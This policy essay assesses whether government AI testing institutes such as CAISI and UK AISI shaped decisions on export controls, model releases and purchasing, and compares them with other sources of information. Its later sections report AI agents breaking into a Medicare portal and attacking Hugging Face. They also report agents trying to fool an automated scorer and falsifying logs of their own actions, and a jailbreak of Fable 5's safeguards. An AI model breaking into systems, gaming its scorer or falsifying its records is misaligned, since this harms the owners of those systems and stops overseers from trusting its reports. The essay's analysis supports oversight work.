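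Most other reporting supports Transformer's claim. This corroboration matters because the article relies partly on unnamed sources and argues for a stronger CAISI. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides and never mention CAISI in their account of the decision. Jassy raised the flaw during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. Transformer also lists seven officials who, according to Politico, took part in the discussions, and Fall is not among them.

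The best evidence against Transformer's account is House committee testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

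Kessler's answer shows where the department assesses models, but not that CAISI had found a reason for the controls. An official defending a disputed decision would probably mention his department's experts whether or not they had found one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigator thinks it 20% likely that CAISI's findings were decisive, and that Kessler was 90% likely to give this answer if they were and 70% likely if they weren't. His answer then raises the investigator's estimate only to 24%.

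Both accounts could be partly true. A flaw in the model's safeguards would alarm officials only if they already believed the underlying model was dangerous, and CAISI may have strengthened that belief. But officials had been hearing from Anthropic and UK AISI since April how good the Mythos models were at hacking, and the new information that week came from Amazon.

Officials were already suspicious of Anthropic before Amazon's report, so the report is only part of the explanation. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) says that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier. According to the White House, it had learned that a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111, including a South Korean telecoms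 company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported that suspicion of China was part of the reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes, however, that this account had a single source and that Anthropic said the government never raised the matter. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had cut off a telecoms company weeks earlier at the government's request. Anthropic's statement and the source's can both be true if officials complained about that customer but never gave it as a reason for the June controls.

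There were other grievances against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also blamed the company for releasing Fable 5 before they had set up the clearinghouse that might have approved it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw.

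These causes probably worked together. The earlier threat shows that some officials were ready to use export controls before they heard from Amazon, and Jassy's call explains why they acted on 12 June. Hoefer warns that almost everything in the public record is secondhand, much of it from people with an interest in how others see the episode. But if CAISI's findings drove the decision, it is unclear why officials acted the day after Jassy's call and not when CAISI finished its tests.

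### The comparison officials needed

That Friday afternoon, officials needed to know whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic said that day that it had checked and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. The company later reported that several less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

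Officials had good reason to discount this claim from a company about to lose its best product. An independent tester is most useful in a dispute like this, where the only people with the facts have an interest in the answer. CAISI's reports on Chinese models already consist largely of comparisons between models. A full study takes CAISI weeks, but it could have run Amazon's prompts on a few rival models much faster, since Anthropic had a first answer within hours.

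If CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's claim, officials would have known that withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little while taking a tool away from people who repair software. In the invented example of the network-hardening programme, the institute was more useful than the developer's report mainly because it avoided false alarms, and the Fable 5 case looks like a real instance of a false alarm.

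The comparison might still have changed nothing. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says that Amazon's report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were coming, and a test of the first jailbreak could not have disproved that. If officials mainly worried that a Chinese group might get hold of Mythos 5, the result would have been irrelevant.

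CAISI's findings probably did not cause the controls, and the main problem was officials' lack of willingness to use what CAISI knew. They had easy access to that knowledge, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the letter and its director had reportedly been following the model. Officials also chose the 90-minute deadline, so they could have given CAISI's testers the weekend to assess the model. This conclusion would be wrong if the department's files held a CAISI assessment from before 12 June that recommended restrictions.

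### How Commerce lifted the controls

CAISI played a clearer part in ending the controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 30 June Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

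CAISI's tests may have influenced the approval, since they came before it and examined the flaw that had alarmed officials. But the account of CAISI's conclusions comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. CAISI could hardly publish its own account, because officials had told it that month to stop releasing assessments.

Anthropic's account is also awkward for the government. The old safeguards were in place on 12 June. If CAISI's researchers considered them extraordinarily strong, their findings were an argument against the controls, and officials either didn't have that opinion in time or overruled it.

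The tests of the new classifier also don't explain the first step, the release of Mythos 5 four days before Fable 5, because the classifier was for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The safeguard that mattered was probably limiting the model to organisations the government had approved.

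Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. By 18 June, Politico was reporting a possible deal. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lists what the company had promised in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

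The administration would probably have restored Fable 5 eventually without CAISI. The centre's tests may have led to an earlier restoration and affected what Anthropic had to fix beforehand, and they gave Lutnick a technical reason to approve a model he had restricted 18 days earlier. Officials used CAISI's information once they needed a way to settle the dispute. Transformer is right about the controls, but probably too dismissive of the centre's role in lifting them.

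Anthropic also offered CAISI and other agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the agencies' research. Testers usually have to ask for these things, and the company offered them after the government had shown it could take a product off the market.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, another developer released a new generation of models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) does not name the developer, but its description fits OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials. The developer had shown officials what the models could do, and it told them who the partners were. It called the arrangement a "short-term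 step" towards wider release in the following weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government choosing his customers.

OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models in an afternoon, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request, and this time the government did not need an export-control letter. The process in Trump's June executive order was still voluntary on paper, but Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored it.

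By July the administration had approved the wider release. Transformer says CAISI was again "only peripherally involved". It is unclear who asked for the delay, who ended it, or what CAISI had told them and when.

Without those dates, nobody can check even whether a finding came before the decision. The most likely explanation for the delay is a general policy rather than a particular result. The executive order had described a stage in which trusted partners get a model before everyone else, officials were still working out how that stage would operate, and they gave Mythos 5 similar terms on the same day. If officials would have asked OpenAI to wait regardless of what the tests found, CAISI's information made no difference to that request, though it could still have influenced how long the wait lasted.

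CAISI's influence on GPT-5.6 is therefore unproven, and it probably did not cause the delay. The weakness seems to have been in the link between testing and decisions, because no public rule connected a test result to a release date. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the Anthropic controls, and the same complaint applies here. If officials had announced, for example, that OpenAI could release the model once CAISI's testers had tried for 200 hours and failed to break its safeguards, OpenAI would have known what to prepare for, and outsiders could have seen whether the test affected the decision.

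### Decisions about Chinese models

CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, so the report cannot have caused the first American restrictions on DeepSeek, which came months earlier. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, and Texas banned it from state devices at the end of that month. Bureaus of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had reportedly banned it too by March.

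CAISI's evaluation would also have been an odd basis for the bans, which responded mainly to fears about what happened to users' data on Chinese servers. CAISI had tested downloaded copies on servers it controlled. Its results are more relevant to whether agencies or their contractors can run a downloaded DeepSeek model themselves, which a ban on the app may leave open. Doing so would keep their data off Chinese servers, but an agent running on the model would still be easy to hijack. An agency rule that restricted downloaded models and cited the hijacking results as its reason would be much better evidence of CAISI's influence than another ban on the app.

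Lutnick seems to have cited the DeepSeek report to support a view he already held. In NIST's announcement he concluded that relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous, though CAISI had tested only three foreign models, all from one Chinese company. In June 2025, months before the report came out, he had told CAISI to assess the systems of "adversary" countries. He would probably have said something similar if DeepSeek's models had been harder to hijack.

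The announcement of UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was quieter. It contains no statement from Lutnick or any other politician, although the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind American models would have suited him. Perhaps boasting would have been awkward in a joint assessment with the British, or perhaps it was harder to celebrate when a Chinese model could take over a simulated company network.

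Export controls on Chinese developers would be a more substantial use of the reports. S&P Global reports that Kessler's bureau had blacklisted no new organisations since October 2025. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, this was the bureau's longest such gap since 2008. CAISI published its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro during that gap, so by mid-July 2026 neither had led the bureau to blacklist the company concerned. A report that a model is good at mathematics and bad at hacking gives no legal reason to punish its maker, so the bureau did not necessarily ignore the findings.

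The capability lag could also inform decisions about chip exports. Padilla pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China, in exchange for a share of the proceeds. An official who favours such sales could say that an eight-month lag makes them safe, while an opponent could say that the lag exists because China lacks chips and that sales would close it. CAISI's figure cannot settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about the cause of the lag, not only its length. The figure would be more useful if officials said in advance what length of lag would make them stop the sales.

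CAISI published these reports, and politicians quote them. The reports have given officials and members of Congress figures to use in arguments, which may gradually change how they think. The evidence that they changed any particular decision is much weaker. The information was good enough for several practical choices, and publication got it to the people making them. The main obstacle is again the government's limited willingness to use the information, or at least to say beforehand which choice depends on it.

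### Buying AI for the government

In March 2026 CAISI made an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI models. CAISI would help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal work, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, adds that CAISI would write guidelines for assessing a system before an agency adopts it, help agencies measure how well the system works afterwards, and support purchasing in other ways.

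Helping agencies choose models is a more promising use of CAISI's skills than responding to a crisis over a single model. Agencies choose software all the time, no developer can veto their choice, and test results that arrive a month late can still inform the next contract. Even small gains could cover the cost. If choosing a better model saved a hypothetical $50,000 per purchase, CAISI would have to change 200 purchases a year to recover the $10m that Congress allocates to it.

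Both accounts date from the week of the announcement, too early for the agreement to have affected a purchase. Neither names a purchase that the agreement was expected to change. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it currently evaluates models, what standards it would use, or whether it would publish the results. If the results stay private, a company that loses a sale will not know whether its model failed a test.

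An agency could follow CAISI's advice on measurement closely and still reject the model that did best on security, because other considerations may outweigh the tests. At the time of the agreement, the administration had already banned the models of Anthropic, a leading developer, throughout the government because of the Pentagon dispute. The ban was based on contract terms, not on how well the models worked. GSA was also drafting a contract clause that would let the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety and truthfulness.

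The agreement gives CAISI good information to offer and a direct channel to buyers, but its influence on purchasing is unproven. USAi could easily supply the evidence. If GSA recorded which model an agency preferred before it saw CAISI's measurements and which one it bought afterwards, anyone with access to the records could count how often agencies changed their choice.

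## Other ways for a government to learn the same things

An institute is valuable only for what it adds to what a government could learn from the next best source. The obvious alternative is the developer, but governments can also read the work of private evaluators and research groups, ask their intelligence agencies, or pass laws that make companies answer questions.

| Source | Access to models | Independence from developers | Use of secret threat information | Speed | Cost to the government |
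|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | Complete | None | Rare | Immediate, if the company chooses | Almost none |
| Private evaluators such as METR | What the developer grants | Partial, since the developer sets the terms | Rare | Weeks | Little or none |
| Research groups such as Epoch AI | Mostly public models | Usually high | None | Days or weeks after release | None |
| Intelligence agencies | Voluntary, or through spying | High | Full | Unknown | Hidden in larger budgets |
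| Disclosure and audit laws | What the law covers | High, if officials can check the answers | Rare | Months so far | Enforcement staff |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Voluntary | High, though they need developers' goodwill | Yes | From before release to months after | About £66m and $10m a year |

A developer can study its model for months with the safeguards off, so its system card is based on better access than outsiders usually get. But the developer decides which tests to publish, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro.

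Research groups already duplicate some of the institutes' published work. For example, Epoch AI and CAISI both estimated how far GLM-5.3 trailed American models in hacking. But Epoch AI cannot switch off the filters on a closed model, and it normally can't test such a model until the public can use it.

Intelligence agencies know the most about who might misuse a model, and the NSA can now test its hacking skills before release if the developer agrees. But few people outside the security agencies can use their results.

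### Relying on the developer: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

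| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
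| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the government, and then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to share even partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

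The known harm was small. OpenAI said its own review had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. But the portal stayed online for more than a month after OpenAI recorded the incident, and a criminal could have found the same flaw.

The government's own systems also missed the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay but said investigators would also examine the government's failure to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

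Australia already had an AI safety institute, but the institute heard about the breach only on day 92. One of the responsible minister's staff had proposed telling it because "we will get asked when they were advised", which suggests that nobody had expected it to help with the response.

It probably could not have found the breach by testing models. A test can show that a model is able to break into websites and sometimes does so without instructions, but not that one agent entered one server on a particular morning in June. Someone had to search OpenAI's records to learn that. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That would use up CAISI's annual allocation from Congress in less than three weeks.

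The case is therefore a strong reason not to rely on developers to volunteer bad news, but it does little to support having an institute. A legal duty to report promptly would address the 29-day delay more directly than an institute would. Australia is considering such a duty, and OpenAI says it would welcome it.

### Private investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its records after its agents' more serious attack on Hugging Face in July. The company had not known at the time what the agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It then invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour.

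They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), 36 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The researchers also changed the explanation for the attack. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that, by mistake, could not be solved. A government that believed the early accounts might have told testers to guard their answers more closely. METR's account also gives testers a reason to check that every task can be solved.

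In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. A regulator who demands a company's logs therefore can't assume they are accurate, even if the company is honest.

OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine. It excluded from the investigation the agents' later break-in to its own systems and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but the company limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

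The researchers were at OpenAI for only six days, spread over three visits. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, and they learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name. They had to use AI to read most of the transcripts, and Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI tended to treat whatever the agents had written as true (The New York Times, republished as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

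Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in at OpenAI's own systems was probably a better guide to how serious the incident was.

METR's researchers were unusually frank about their incentives. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. UK AISI has the same reason to be tactful, but a company can't normally edit what the institute tells ministers in private.

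Private evaluators can get as much access as the institutes and may sometimes get more. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Any official could read it for free, so a similar report from an institute would add little beyond answers that METR had not sought or could not publish.

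### What legal power adds

A law can make a company answer questions it would rather avoid. In the United States, reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face is still voluntary. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The New York Times that, because of this, he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that the breach showed the need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

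The European Union already has such requirements. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and other information, and can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

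The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", although he thought they were less simple than that.

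According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Both had handed over documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the office considered the documents insufficient. UK AISI or CAISI could have asked for more, but could not have fined a company for a misleading answer.

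By mid-October the Commission had announced no breach of the Act and no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the European market. Until this is settled, the Commission's powers are weakest inside companies testing their own models, where the summer's worst incidents happened.

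The duty to report accidents has a similar gap. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, though the office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before developers must report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

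Even so, the European Commission heard about the Hugging Face attack sooner than the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The approaching enforcement date may have encouraged the companies to cooperate. But Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, so OpenAI could not have kept its part quiet for long, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach.

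A regulator with the power to question companies also needs people who can judge the answers. The AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). METR gives the office technical support. The Commission therefore needs much of the expertise that Britain put into UK AISI. The Commission also has a tool for whistleblowers, who may know things that a company hides from regulators and testers.

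Illinois has an audit law, but it does not begin until 2028, too late to inform any decision about the models of 2026 and 2027. An audit could reveal more than a company's written reply, because someone outside the company would check its claims.

Disclosure laws are also limited, however well drafted, because a company can disclose only what it knows. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that before GPT-5's release UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in it that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed. If OpenAI had not found these vulnerabilities itself, no demand for its documents would have revealed them. The Commission could use its power to evaluate models to look for such flaws, but it would then be doing an institute's work with a stronger right of access.

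### Evaluators inside companies and a clearing house

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's visits to OpenAI show why embedding evaluators could help. When something went wrong, researchers who were there all year would already know how the company's systems worked and would not need to learn the agents' vocabulary in six days. An evaluator inside OpenAI could also have known about the Medicare breach by 12 August, but Australia would have heard sooner only if the evaluator had been free to tell it. If the contract lets the company decide who receives the findings, embedding evaluators helps the company understand itself but may not inform any government.

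The companies could also later limit evaluators' access or stop using evaluators altogether, as the Associated Press points out. An evaluator who depends on a company for access to its offices may find it harder to criticise that company than a visitor would.

A clearing house would deal with part of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by company fees, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Companies could no longer choose the most lenient auditor, and an auditor who wrote a harsh report would not have to worry about losing the company's business.

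The fees would be optional, though, so a developer that disliked its auditor could presumably leave. The proposal also argues for private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions weaken the independence of federal agencies. But the clearing house that accredits the auditors would be federal too, and a president who wanted gentler audits could put pressure on its staff. Softening audits this way would probably still be harder than changing one institute's report, because several firms would do the work and each would have a reputation to protect.

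If these arrangements worked, the case for government testing would be weaker, and it would be hard to answer Logan Koepke's question about what role it had left. Private evaluators would see more of each company than UK AISI does, developers would pay them, and a law could require them to send their results to officials. But the clearing house is only a proposal, and evaluators inside companies still depend on those companies' promises. Closing an institute now because these arrangements might work later would leave officials relying mainly on voluntary reports.

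### Whether only the state can use its secrets

CEPA gives the main reply to Koepke's question. It argues that national institutes are useful because they can see national-security information that developers lack, and that Britain benefits from its place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. (The article's author is a Google public policy fellow, and Google is one of the companies whose models UK AISI tests.)

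DualChem, a chemistry test published in October, shows where such information might matter. Scale AI built it with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it asks 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve either good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. Even when the models recognised that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it.

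Scale could measure all this without secret information. But whether a correct answer is dangerous depends on what would-be attackers already know and where they get stuck, and the best evidence about that may be classified. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the government also had to analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Scale sells testing services, so it would benefit if private firms built the tests, but it did not claim it could replace the officials.

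The reply is therefore somewhat convincing for chemical and biological weapons and for attacks by foreign states, but much less so for comparing the abilities of public models. Nothing published about the British and American institutes shows that secret information has changed a test's conclusion, although such a case would probably be secret too.

A government may not need an institute to learn these things. Governments already give security clearances to contractors, and could do the same for METR's researchers. An intelligence agency could also hire its own testers, as the NSA's role in the classified American process suggests. But cleared contractors could answer only the questions the government gave them, and might also be working for the developer. An intelligence agency would avoid both problems, but would find it harder to publish results or discuss them with foreign companies.

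### What an institute duplicates and what it adds

Private groups could do most of the institutes' published work on models that anyone can use or download. They already publish comparisons of Chinese and American models, sometimes within days of a release. An institute can make ministers more willing to believe those results, but it rarely gives the government facts that were unavailable elsewhere.

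Governments have at least two better sources than the institutes for incidents inside companies. Officials learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and METR told them why the agents at Hugging Face acted as they did. If companies had to report incidents and give access to investigators they did not choose, a government would learn more than it would from another round of tests before release.

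METR has had similar access to unreleased models, so its tests partly duplicate UK AISI's. UK AISI's advantage is that it can test rival companies' models in the same way, ask the questions ministers need answered, and report to them without first giving the developer the right to edit the results. A private evaluator could do all of this under a government contract, but it would then be doing the same job as the institute.

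The hardest thing for a government to learn elsewhere is what a particular model would let a particular enemy do. To judge this, someone needs access to the model before release, with its safeguards reduced, and secret intelligence about the enemy. In Britain, UK AISI seems best placed to combine these. In the United States, CAISI can do so for biology and chemistry, but the NSA could now do so for hacking without CAISI.

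Governments also need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, even if they get every evaluation from someone else. An official without technical staff would have had trouble judging how much METR's conclusions depended on an AI that believed the agents. A small team could judge evaluations without testing every new model, though it would probably have to run some tests to stay competent.

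Since the halt in June 2026, CAISI has published assessments only of Chinese models, which is the part of its work that private groups could most easily replace. If it is still producing knowledge that nobody else can, that knowledge is in unpublished reports.
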